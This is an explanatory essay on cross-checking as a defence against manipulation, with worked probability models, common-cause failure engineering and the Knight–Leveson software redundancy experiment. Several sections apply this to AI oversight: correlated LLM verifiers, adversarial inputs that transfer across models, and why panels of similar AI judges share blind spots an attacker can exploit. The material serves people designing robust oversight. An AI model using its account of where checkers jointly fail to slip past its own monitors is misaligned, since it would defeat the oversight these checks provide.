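# Cross-checking as a defence against manipulation, and its limits

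## What is cross-checking, and why might it stop manipulation?

Cross-checking means comparing two or more judgments or sources before accepting a claim or taking an action. Accountants compare ledgers, reporters compare informants' accounts, engineers compare sensor readings, and AI developers have one model review another's output. Most of these practices developed to catch honest mistakes, and it is much less settled whether they also catch deliberate deception.

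Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email that seems to come from a regular supplier, saying that it has changed banks and asking for this week's payment to go to a new account. The email is forged well enough that the clerk sees nothing wrong with it. Before paying, she calls the supplier on a number that her company has had on file for years. The supplier's bookkeeper has never heard of the new account, so she doesn't send the money. The FBI calls this common type of fraud business email compromise, and its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts the losses for 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud.

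A *checker* is any person, AI model, program or procedure that judges whether to accept a claim or action, so the clerk and the bookkeeper are both checkers. The phone call is a *cross-check* because it compares a second judgment with the first before anyone acts. On her own, the clerk would have committed a *miss*, which means accepting something that a checker should have rejected. If the supplier really had changed banks and nobody had told the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper's "no" would have been a *false alarm*, which means rejecting something that a checker should have accepted. The forged email is *manipulation*, an input that someone chose to make a checker believe or do something it would reject if it saw the situation correctly.

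The company also needs a rule for combining the answers. Here, one rejection is enough to block the payment, which is a *veto rule*. A larger firm might ask three managers and pay if two approve. This is a *majority rule*, where more than half of the checkers must agree. The veto rule lets fewer forgeries through but holds up more genuine payments. The majority rule works better when one manager is confused or on holiday, but a forger has to fool only two of the three.

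The check depends on where the clerk got the phone number. Had she rung the number in the email, she would have reached the forger, and both checks would have rested on the same falsehood. Engineers call that a *common cause*, a single fault or falsehood that makes several checkers fail together. iDrop News's *FBI Says Cybercrime Cost Americans a Record $21 Billion in 2025* reports similar advice from the FBI, which tells consumers to hang up on anyone who claims to be from their bank's fraud team and ring the number on the back of their card. Swindlers can now easily fake email addresses, phone calls and even video calls. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately, and PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* lists business email compromise among the frauds in which criminals use AI.

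A forger could still defeat the call-back by ringing the company a month beforehand and persuading someone to change the number on file.

### Two meanings of "failsafe"

People call a safeguard of this type a failsafe, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that something has "no chance of failure" (Merriam-Webster, *fail-safe*), or that it is "designed to return to a safe condition in the event of a failure" (Dictionary.com, *fail-safe*). Dictionary.com also describes the military system that made the word famous, in which bombers fly to a prearranged point and cannot go further without direct orders from a designated authority. Nobody can arm their warheads until they have passed that point. If the radio breaks, no order arrives and the attack does not go ahead, so the system is safe in that case even though the radio is unreliable.

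Only the second meaning describes something that anyone can build, for reasons long known in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. In penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems, users had always managed to obtain information they had no right to, and nobody at the time had a complete method for building large systems without flaws. Similarly, to know that a checker that judges emails or arguments never misses, one would have to know that no input fools it.

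One principle Saltzer and Schroeder recommended was fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless it identifies a condition that permits it. The system therefore tends to refuse access in cases nobody foresaw.

Machine learning developers face a similar choice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, takes seriously the possibility that even superintelligent systems will never be robust to inputs built to exploit them. Developers can try to make the systems robust anyway, or they can look for "fault tolerant" ways of keeping AI to its intended purposes that still work when some components are vulnerable. The essay favours the fault-tolerant approach as highly neglected and plausibly tractable, but grants that it needs a lot more work. A *failsafe*, in the sense useful here, is a fault-tolerant safeguard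 meant to leave the system in a safe state when other parts have failed.

When checkers disagree, the clerk can safely stop, wait and ask somebody, because a late payment does little harm and a wrong one may be impossible to recover. Other situations have no safe way to pause. A pilot whose instruments disagree cannot halt in mid-air, and a doctor with two conflicting test results may have a patient who will die without the drug. In these cases somebody has to decide in advance which mistake would be worse, and the safety of the cross-check depends on that decision.

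An attacker may also want to stop legitimate actions. Saltzer and Schroeder count preventing legitimate users from using a system as a security violation in its own right, a form of sabotage. Under a strict veto rule, anyone who can make one checker reject payments can hold up every payment the company makes.

### Why manipulation differs from error

Saltzer and Schroeder also separated mistakes from attacks. Many commercial systems of their day had features that stopped users from damaging files by accident. These features could work well enough that any remaining breach was probably deliberate, but they wrote that it would still be wrong to say these systems provided any security. They include cross-checks in their list of security techniques, but as a way to keep security intact when hardware or software fails.

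A made-up example shows how random forgeries differ from ones an attacker chooses. Suppose that 10,000 different forgeries are possible, that each of two checkers misses 100 of them, and that exactly one forgery gets past both. If forgeries arrive at random, each checker misses one in a hundred and the pair together miss one in ten thousand. The checkers then meet the strict definition of *independence*, because one checker's failure on a case doesn't change the chance that the other fails on it. But an attacker who finds the one forgery that beats both checkers gets through every time he uses it.

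The checkers are the same in both halves of that example. Chance faults aren't aimed at the checkers' weaknesses, so what matters is how often a case happens to fall where those weaknesses overlap. An attacker searches for the overlap, so the protection depends on whether any exists and how hard it is to find. A pair of checkers can therefore have an excellent record on ordinary mistakes and be nearly useless against someone who has done the search.

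Replicated computer systems face a version of this problem. Byzantine fault tolerance methods run the same service on several machines, so that it keeps working even if some of them misbehave in arbitrary ways. As *Schneider on Security* notes, these methods assume that the failure of one machine is unlikely to affect another. That is reasonable for breakdowns if the machines are physically separate and have limited connections between them, but not for attacks, because an attacker who compromised one replica could probably compromise the others by repeating the same attack. If the service holds secrets, each replica is also another place from which to steal them.

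### The argument in premises

The case for cross-checking as a defence against manipulation is short enough to write out:

1. A manipulator who wants a bad claim or action to go through must fool every checker that matters.
2. The checkers have different weaknesses.
3. So fooling all of them is much harder than fooling one.

Saltzer and Schroeder had already described something close to this, which they called "separation of privilege". Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes the passage, which credits R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea was relevant to computers. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because its owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects.

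That sentence overstates the protection against deception by treating deceptions like accidents. Two keyholders will rarely lose their keys on the same day, but a single forged order from the superior they both answer to may well persuade both to turn their keys. The principle is sound where the deceiver needs a separate trick for each keyholder.

A manipulator must fool every checker only if the organisation lets each of them veto a request and allows no way round the veto. If the clerk may skip the phone call when an invoice is urgent, the manipulator only has to write "urgent" in the subject line. Such loopholes are common, but the people who run the system can look for them in advance and close them.

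The second premise, that the checkers have different weaknesses, is the most disputed, partly because it can mean two things. It may mean that the checkers usually make mistakes on different cases, which a record of their past mistakes can support. But the conclusion depends on a stronger claim, that inputs which fool all the checkers do not exist or are hard to find. Past mistakes are weak evidence for this because most of them happened when nobody was looking for such inputs.

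The clerk's phone call to the supplier is a reasonably independent check on the email, because the two fail in different ways. An attacker needs some skill with words to write a convincing email, but getting past the call takes control of a phone line, a change to the company's files or an accomplice at the supplier. Two clerks who read the same email are much less independent, since they have had the same training and know the same letterhead. Two copies of one AI model reading the same text are hardly independent at all.

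Even where the premises hold, we can conclude only that cross-checking makes manipulation harder, not that it makes it impossible. Someone trying to steal three million dollars will put more effort into getting past a second checker than someone trying to steal three thousand.

### How the question came up in AI safety

An early and unusually direct version of the question in AI safety appears in the comments on a post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. Dai published "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" on the forum LessWrong on 16 December 2018 (GreaterWrong, 2018). One problem was that well-meaning AI systems might accidentally corrupt people's values, for instance by producing moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. The other was that people might use AI systems to corrupt one another's values on purpose.

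Dai thought that attackers would have the advantage in such a contest. Manipulating someone is an optimisation problem in which success is easy to test, since the attacker only has to check whether the target has been persuaded. Defence has no equally clear test, because it is hard to say what separates manipulation from useful information. A person could refuse all outside contact, but this would be a veto on everything and would cause many false alarms. Dai also thought it would badly damage that person's own moral development.

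His comparison was with *adversarial examples*, inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph as something else entirely because of changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers have also made malicious software that a detector passes as harmless. Dai suspected that human judgment has similar weaknesses. He suggested that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with bad behaviour all around it. If he is right, the second premise is doubtful from the start, because two checkers with large areas of weakness are more likely to share some of them.

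One commenter thought the analogy was weaker than it looked, because people have slow, explicit reasoning (system 2) as well as quick intuition (system 1), and should be able to use the slow kind to notice when something is off. Dai partly agreed. He replied that the two systems do cross-check each other, and that people feel confused when they conflict. But he said both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what he already wants to believe, or one can give such a confident answer that it overrides the other. He was also unsure what the safe course is for a person who is confused about his own values. He expected cross-checking to hold up against other humans much of the time, with possible exceptions such as cults and conspiracy theories, but to fail under "heavier optimization power", meaning a more capable and thorough search for whatever works on a given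 mind.

Then, in brackets, he asked whether anyone had tried the idea on machines, with "heterogeneous systems cross-checking each other" as a defence against adversarial examples. "Not exactly", came the answer. Adversarial examples tend to transfer across different deep-learning architectures, "so ensembles mostly don't help". (An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs one combines, and *transfer* is the success of a manipulation built against one checker when someone tries it on another.)

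The person who answered was almost certainly Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He mentions in the thread that he writes a newsletter, and Dai refers to his recent interview about human values and distributional shift, which happens when a learned system faces conditions unlike those it learned from. Both details fit the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, where Shah discusses that problem and says he writes the Alignment Newsletter.

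Shah said he had heard this in conversation and could not cite a source. His answer also did not quite address Dai's question. Dai had asked about systems that differ in kind, but deep-learning models with different architectures still learn in much the same way. Two other remarks in the same comment were more relevant to the question. Shah said that researchers had trained separate systems to detect adversarial alterations, and that methods that classify an image by comparing it with stored examples seemed to be more robust. He did not know whether anyone had combined such methods with deep learning. Another participant in the discussion doubted that remedies for software vulnerabilities would look much like remedies for human ones, which is a reason for caution in applying results on image classifiers to people.

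Later research has complicated the claim about transfer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between models. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, note that examples aimed at one chosen wrong answer transfer less well than examples aimed at any wrong answer. This offers some protection when a checker has many possible answers. It offers less to the clerk, who can only pay or refuse, because her only wrong answer to a forgery is to pay, which is what the forger wants.

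## How much protection does each extra checker add?

The clerk can only pay or refuse, so she can make two kinds of error, and we can calculate the value of a second or third opinion from their rates. Suppose three checkers at a company review every payment request. Each misses 10% of manipulations and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest requests. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

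The three checkers are easiest to analyse when they are independent, because we can then multiply their separate probabilities, as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) sets out. They have to be independent among the manipulations and, separately, among the honest requests. Across all requests, competent checkers will agree most of the time, which does no harm, because they are all responding to whether the request is genuine.

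### Veto or majority

Under the veto rule, a manipulation gets through only if all three checkers miss it, which happens 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of the time. But an honest request also has to get past all three. Each checker passes it 95% of the time, so all three pass it 85.7% of the time, and the company blocks the other 14.3% of honest requests.

Under the majority rule, a manipulation succeeds if it fools at least two of the three checkers. The probability of fooling a given pair but not the third checker is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%, or 2.7% across the three possible pairs. Fooling all three adds 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation for false alarms gives 0.7%.

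| Rule | Manipulations missed | Honest requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One checker alone | 10% | 5% |
| Veto (one rejection blocks) | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Majority (two rejections block) | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three rejections needed to block | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The majority rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single checker. The veto rule cuts misses by a further factor of 28 but produces about 20 times as many false alarms as the majority rule.

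Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on how rare manipulations are. If 10 in every 10,000 requests are forgeries, the veto rule lets through 0.01 forgeries on average and the majority rule 0.28. The veto rule also holds up about 1,425 honest payments, while the majority rule holds up 72. So moving from majority to veto causes about 5,000 extra false alarms for each extra forgery stopped. If it takes $20 of staff time to clear an honest payment, the veto rule pays for itself only when the average forgery would cost the company more than $100,000. If one request in a hundred is a forgery, that threshold drops to about $10,000.

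The cost of vetoes also rises with every checker who holds one. Ten independent checkers would block 40% of honest requests between them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher and mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two alternatives, one of which is correct. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), there are two conditions:

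1. The voters are independent.
2. Every voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half.

If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 68% of the time on a two-option question, a majority of three is right about 76% of the time and a majority of nine about 87%. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a big enough group settles close to 68%, and any share above half is a majority.

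Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that 100,000 independent voters who are each right only 51% of the time would produce a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as evidence against the theorem's conditions, because real electorates are far from infallible.

When each voter is right less than half the time, the effect described by Condorcet's jury theorem reverses, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Nine independent voters who are each right 40% of the time have a correct majority only 27% of the time. This matters because a good manipulation makes a typical checker more likely to be wrong than right. If a forgery has a 60% chance of fooling each of three independent checkers, majority rule passes it 65% of the time, which is worse than asking one checker. A veto rule, under which a single objection rejects the forgery,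 passes it only 22% of the time. Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the checkers already have, while a veto helps as long as each checker has some chance of objecting.

The independence condition causes more trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters may not be independent even if they vote in secret and never talk to each other, because they may share evidence, a way of thinking, or a hot and noisy room. If one of them gets the answer wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

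Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from communicating with each other. But the advisers all read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same wrong forecast.

If we consider only one problem and one body of evidence, so that everything the voters share is held fixed, their remaining errors may be independent. But nobody can expect voters to be right more than half the time on every problem. In an example from the same paper, voters are right 99% of the time on the easy half of problems and 49% of the time on the hard half. A very large group is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so its majority is right only about half the time, while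 a single voter is right 74% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a replacement theorem for voters who tend to find more problems easy than hard. Specifically, a voter's chance of being right must be at least as likely to lie a given distance above one half as the same distance below it, a condition the 99/49 example fails. Bigger groups then do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of problems that are easy. If that share is 80%, no number of advisers gets beyond 80%. A manipulator works by producing hard problems, so during an attack he partly controls the share that are easy.

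### When two checkers miss the same case

Shared errors also weaken the veto rule, and the effect is easy to calculate for two checkers. Let p be each checker's miss rate, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the checkers are independent and 1 if they always miss the same cases.

Give each checker a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The average score is p, and its variance is p(1 − p). Multiplying the variance by the correlation gives the covariance, r·p(1 − p), which is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds the figure for independent checkers. So:

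joint miss rate = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each checker misses 10% of manipulations (p = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.4 (r = 0.4), both miss 0.01 + 0.036 = 4.6% of manipulations, compared with 1% if they were independent. Once the first checker has missed a manipulation, the second misses it 46% of the time instead of 10%, because the first miss is a sign that the manipulation is hard to detect.

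If false alarms have the same correlation, two checkers with vetoes tend to flag the same honest requests. Together they block about 8% of honest requests, while independent checkers would block nearly 10%.

The correlation can also be negative. Two checkers who each miss 10% of manipulations, but never the same ones, have a correlation of about −0.11 and together miss nothing, whereas independent checkers would together miss 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls negative correlation rare, but a company could try to create some by telling the second checker to look for what the first usually misses.

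With a third checker, the correlation for every pair no longer determines how often all the checkers fail together. Suppose each pair jointly misses 4.6% of manipulations. All three might miss the same 4.6%, or each pair might have separate blind spots, so that no manipulation fools all three. Both are possible with r = 0.4 for every pair. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites a general proof by Josef Chen that correlations between pairs of language models cannot determine how often a whole pool of them fails at once.

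### The common-cause floor

Reliability engineers often estimate the shared failures directly. K. N. Fleming introduced the *beta-factor model* for this in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* as perhaps the most widely used method across industries. The model divides each component's failures into those where it fails by itself and those where a common cause makes every component fail together. Beta is the share of failures of the second kind.

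Applied to checkers, with b for beta, the model gives this approximate miss rate for n checkers under the veto rule:

miss rate ≈ b·p + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The first term is the common cause, which fools every checker. The second is the chance that all n checkers independently miss the same manipulation. For sensors, a checklist in the engineering standard IEC 61508 gives a range of values for b, with a maximum of 0.1. At that maximum, two checkers miss 1.81% of manipulations, three miss 1.07%, and ten still miss 1%.

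Adding checkers cannot bring the miss rate below that 1%, which equals b times p. Extra checkers reduce only the second term, which is already very small with three. A fourth would lower the miss rate from 1.07% to 1.01% but, if false alarms are independent, would raise the false alarm rate from 14.3% to 18.5%.

Changing the voting rule does not change the floor. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a pair of safety channels in which only one has to work with a set of three in which two must work, and the common-cause term is the same for both. In the payment example, three checkers under the majority rule miss about 3.3%, which includes the same 1%.

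The company can lower the floor by reducing either b or p, and halving either one halves the floor. Rausand and Lundteigen separate the *root cause* of a shared failure from the *coupling factor*, which is what the components have in common that exposes them all to it. Their examples include shared design, software, staff and procedures. If a forger has changed the supplier's phone number in the company's files, that change is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that all three checkers ring the number in the files. Protecting the files would help even a company with one checker. Giving the third checker a different source for the number helps only because there are other checkers to compare with, but it works against any corruption of the files, including kinds nobody has thought of.

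The model is deliberately crude. It assumes that a common cause always defeats every component, which is too pessimistic for a mixed group. For example, a forged letterhead might fool two clerks but not the supplier's bookkeeper. Engineers have models in which a common cause can disable only some components, but these have more parameters to estimate, usually from very few recorded failures.

### Why later checkers face harder cases

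The beta-factor model covers only two kinds of manipulation, those that fool every checker and those that fool each checker independently, by chance. Han allows for everything in between. In Han's setting, a program asks a large language model for an answer and applies the veto rule, returning the answer only if all k verifiers accept it. The verifiers are checking for wrong answers instead of forged invoices.

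Hidayet Aksu's earlier Odds Law covers independent verifiers. Each one that accepts an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by the same factor, so the failure rate shrinks exponentially. Han changes one assumption by giving each wrong answer its own probability of getting past a verifier, close to 0 for a blatant error and close to 1 for a subtle one. The chance that a wrong answer gets past k verifiers is then the average, over all wrong answers, of that probability raised to the power k.

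The first checker removes mostly blatant errors, so the second sees a more deceptive set, and the third a more deceptive set still. Han calls this survivorship. In one version of the model, the miss probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With the payment checkers' values of p = 0.1 and r = 0.4, the first checker in this version misses 10% of manipulations. The second misses 46% of those that reach it, the third 61% and the fourth 70%.

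The three models give very different forecasts for the same 10% checker:

| Checkers, each with a veto | Independent | Common cause, b = 0.1 | Han's Beta model, r = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 0.6% |

Pairs of checkers in the common-cause column have a correlation of only 0.09, which would look close to independence in most records of past mistakes. Yet from seven checkers onwards, that panel misses more than the one with a correlation of 0.4. Its few shared failures affect every checker at once, so adding checkers can't push the miss rate below the rate of those failures. Han's Beta model has no such floor. Its miss rate keeps falling, but only as a power of the number of checkers, so each further improvement takes many more checkers.

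In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong to begin with, and each verifier accepts 30% of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.3. An operator who assumed the verifiers were independent would expect 99.9994% of the answers that pass ten of them to be right. In the model, only 98.2% are right, so the true failure rate is about 3,000 times what the operator expects.

The error rate has a floor here as well if some wrong answers are certain to pass. If 10% of them are, no more than about 91% of the returned answers will be right, however many verifiers the operator adds. Han also shows how hard it would be to tell whether such a limit exists. In a simulation with 4,000 cases, one set of verifiers always accepted a tenth of the errors, and another accepted that tenth 97% of the time. The first set has a ceiling of 91%, while the second can in principle approach 100%. The two sets produced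 nearly the same data with five verdicts on each error, and the difference became clear only with fifty.

Adding verifiers can even make the accepted answers less accurate. Han describes verifiers that accept 30% of wrong answers and 67% of correct ones on average, so each looks useful. The share of surviving answers that are correct rises from 69% after one verifier to 78.7% after five, but falls to 62% after twenty. In this example, very few correct answers are almost certain to pass any given verifier, so a long series eventually rejects nearly all of them, while the most deceptive errors keep getting through. If the company let many checkers veto each payment, forgeries could therefore make up a larger share of the payments it makes, and many genuine suppliers could go unpaid.

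These results come from a model, and Han has tested the method only on simulated data. Measurements on real verifiers are still in progress. The model assumes that all verifiers have the same chance of missing a given error, which suits repeated calls to one AI model or to close relatives of it. Han says that a mixture of different kinds of checkers would need a richer model. Still, the practical advice is the same as the engineers'. Once the correlation is high, money is better spent on a different kind of checker, such as one that uses other evidence, than on more of the same.

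### The effective number of votes

Another formula uses the correlation to calculate how many independent votes would carry as much information as k correlated ones. It comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to correct for respondents who resemble each other.

Suppose that each vote has variance v and each pair of votes has correlation r. The variance of the average of k votes is then (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r). The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

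effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4, three checkers are worth 1.7 independent ones and ten are worth 2.2. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at this r even a panel of thousands is worth no more than 2.5 independent checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine AI models and found that they were worth two independent ones. The formula treats all pairs as about equally correlated, so a panel made up of two groups, with higher correlation within each group than between them, needs a more careful calculation.

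The effective number helps judge whether another vote would make an average much steadier. It is a poor guide to how well the veto rule works, because that depends on how often all the checkers fail at once. The ten checkers in the common-cause example, with a correlation of 0.09, have an effective number of about 5.5. The veto calculation for 5.5 independent checkers gives a miss rate of roughly 0.0003%, but the actual rate is 1%, about 3,000 times higher.

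The effective number also doesn't limit how well an attacker's best input can do. An estimate of r is an average over a collection of cases. In the earlier example with 10,000 possible forgeries, the two checkers had an effective number of exactly two, and one forgery still got past both. The formula doesn't include what an attacker knows or how many attempts he gets.

A low effective number can also understate protection. Three checkers with r = 0.4 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent votes, but if each pair shares blind spots that the third checker doesn't have, no manipulation in the collection fools all three, so the veto rule stops every one. Three fully independent checkers would have let one in a thousand through.

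## What did engineers find when they tested redundancy?

Aircraft, railway signals and nuclear reactors have depended on redundant parts for decades, and engineers have measured how often such parts fail together. Their results concern machinery and software in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to cause a failure.

### Three units and a voter

The classic design for a machine that has to keep running is *triple modular redundancy*. Three identical units each work out an answer from the same input, and a device called the voter passes on the answer that at least two of them agree on. If one unit breaks, the other two outvote it and the machine carries on without a pause. The voter can also report which unit disagreed, so that a technician can replace it before a second one fails.

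If each unit fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three fail together about 0.03% of the time, which is 34 times less often than a single unit fails. But the system also depends on the voter. If the voter fails 0.1% of the time, the whole system fails about 0.13% of the time, which is less than eight times better than one unit. Because the voter is a single point of failure, designers keep it very simple. They can also build three voters, each feeding one of three units in the next stage, so that a broken voter does no more harm than a broken unit, although something at the end of the chain still has to turn three answers into one action. Units that send different answers to different voters are a harder problem.

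Two units can't form a majority, but a disagreement between them shows that at least one is wrong. That can be enough if the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two such failsafe systems, each running a pair of different programs side by side. On the Airbus A310, the programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew can fly and land safely with backup procedures. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red when the two programs disagree.

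Triple modular redundancy works well against faults that affect one unit at a time, such as a worn-out part or a burst of interference on one circuit board. It protects much less against a design flaw, because all three units share it. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that copies of a program have the same weakness, but they also report a partial exception. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines, survived 82% of the failures that software caused. Many software failures happen only when a machine is in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state at once. A second copy can therefore help when a failure depends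 on temporary conditions, but not against an input that defeats the program every time.

### Shared failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have backup pumps, valves and diesel generators, and regulators need to know how often one cause disables several of them. In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory estimates this for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its analysts search plant event reports and equipment failure records for such cases, as the laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes. Ma and Kvarfordt's (2022) edition, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, includes data through 2020.

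The laboratory publishes many of its results as *alpha factors*. Each alpha factor is the share of failure events in a group of similar components that involve a particular number of them, such as exactly one or exactly two. Alpha factors give more detail than the beta-factor model, in which a common cause always disables the whole group. They can differ greatly between types of equipment, which is a reason to analyse pumps, valves and generators separately.

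Even a small share of joint failures greatly raises the chance of losing both generators in a pair. In an invented record of 100 failure events, 97 disabled one generator and three disabled both, so six of the 103 generator failures were shared. If each generator fails 1% of the time, both fail about 0.067% of the time, nearly seven times the 0.01% that would be expected if failures were independent. Most of those double failures have a shared cause and are not two separate failures that happen to coincide.

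Idaho National Laboratory also sorts common-cause events by their cause and by the coupling factor that exposed several components to it. One coupling factor is shared design, since two pumps built from the same faulty drawing have the same defect. Another is shared maintenance, because a technician who misunderstands a setting will probably get it wrong on every pump he services. A shared location is also a coupling factor, since one fire or flood can disable all the components there. In March 2011, a tsunami left the Fukushima Daiichi plant with a single working emergency diesel generator.

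### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes, and copying a program copies its mistakes. In *N-version programming*, separate teams instead write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on the output. Its advocates hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

If two programs each failed once in a thousand cases and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million. That would have saved a great deal of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, and critical aircraft systems have to be far more reliable than that. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*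 that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such high levels of reliability.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption at levels where an experiment was possible. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The programs had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor, a task that came from an aerospace company. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

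Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases. For each case, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier study. The students' programs were good. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 0.07% of cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected.

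| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, written in California, failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have shared none. Program 24 failed on 260 cases, and none of the nine Virginia programs failed on any of those. Pairing program 8 with program 20 would therefore have gained nothing, while pairing it with program 24 would have caught every failure of program 8 in the test.

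About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but allowed only for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused any of the common faults. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

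### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the programmers were students following a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also claimed that their own experiments, with stricter methods, had produced different results.

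In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They conceded that one of those comparisons might be unfair, because the test cases could have been chosen to be difficult. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance cases, which served only to confirm that each program was fit for the experiment. The longer UCLA specification ran to 64 pages partly because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the programs less diverse.

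The UCLA group had counted identical faults in the code and found few. Knight and Leveson pointed out that this count does not test whether programs fail independently, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. In their own experiment, many of the faults that made programs fail together seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991). It too rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Knight took part, so the study was not a wholly outside check, but John Kelly, one of the critics, also took part.

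The complaint about students is harder to dismiss, although it applies equally to the UCLA experiments. Knight and Leveson suggested that professionals might make less varied mistakes than students, but they had no data on this. They concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, so nobody should assume it when calculating the reliability of a system that lives depend on. The evidence supports that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that N-version programming is useless.

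### Why separate teams fail together

The students could not have copied each other's mistakes from 3,000 miles apart. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can share failures without any contact between the teams if some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input is the share of those programs that would fail on it. Choosing two programs at random from this population is the mathematical equivalent of hiring two teams who never communicate. On an input with difficulty d, both programs fail with probability d × d. The overall joint failure rate is the average of d² over all the inputs, and the average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

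joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

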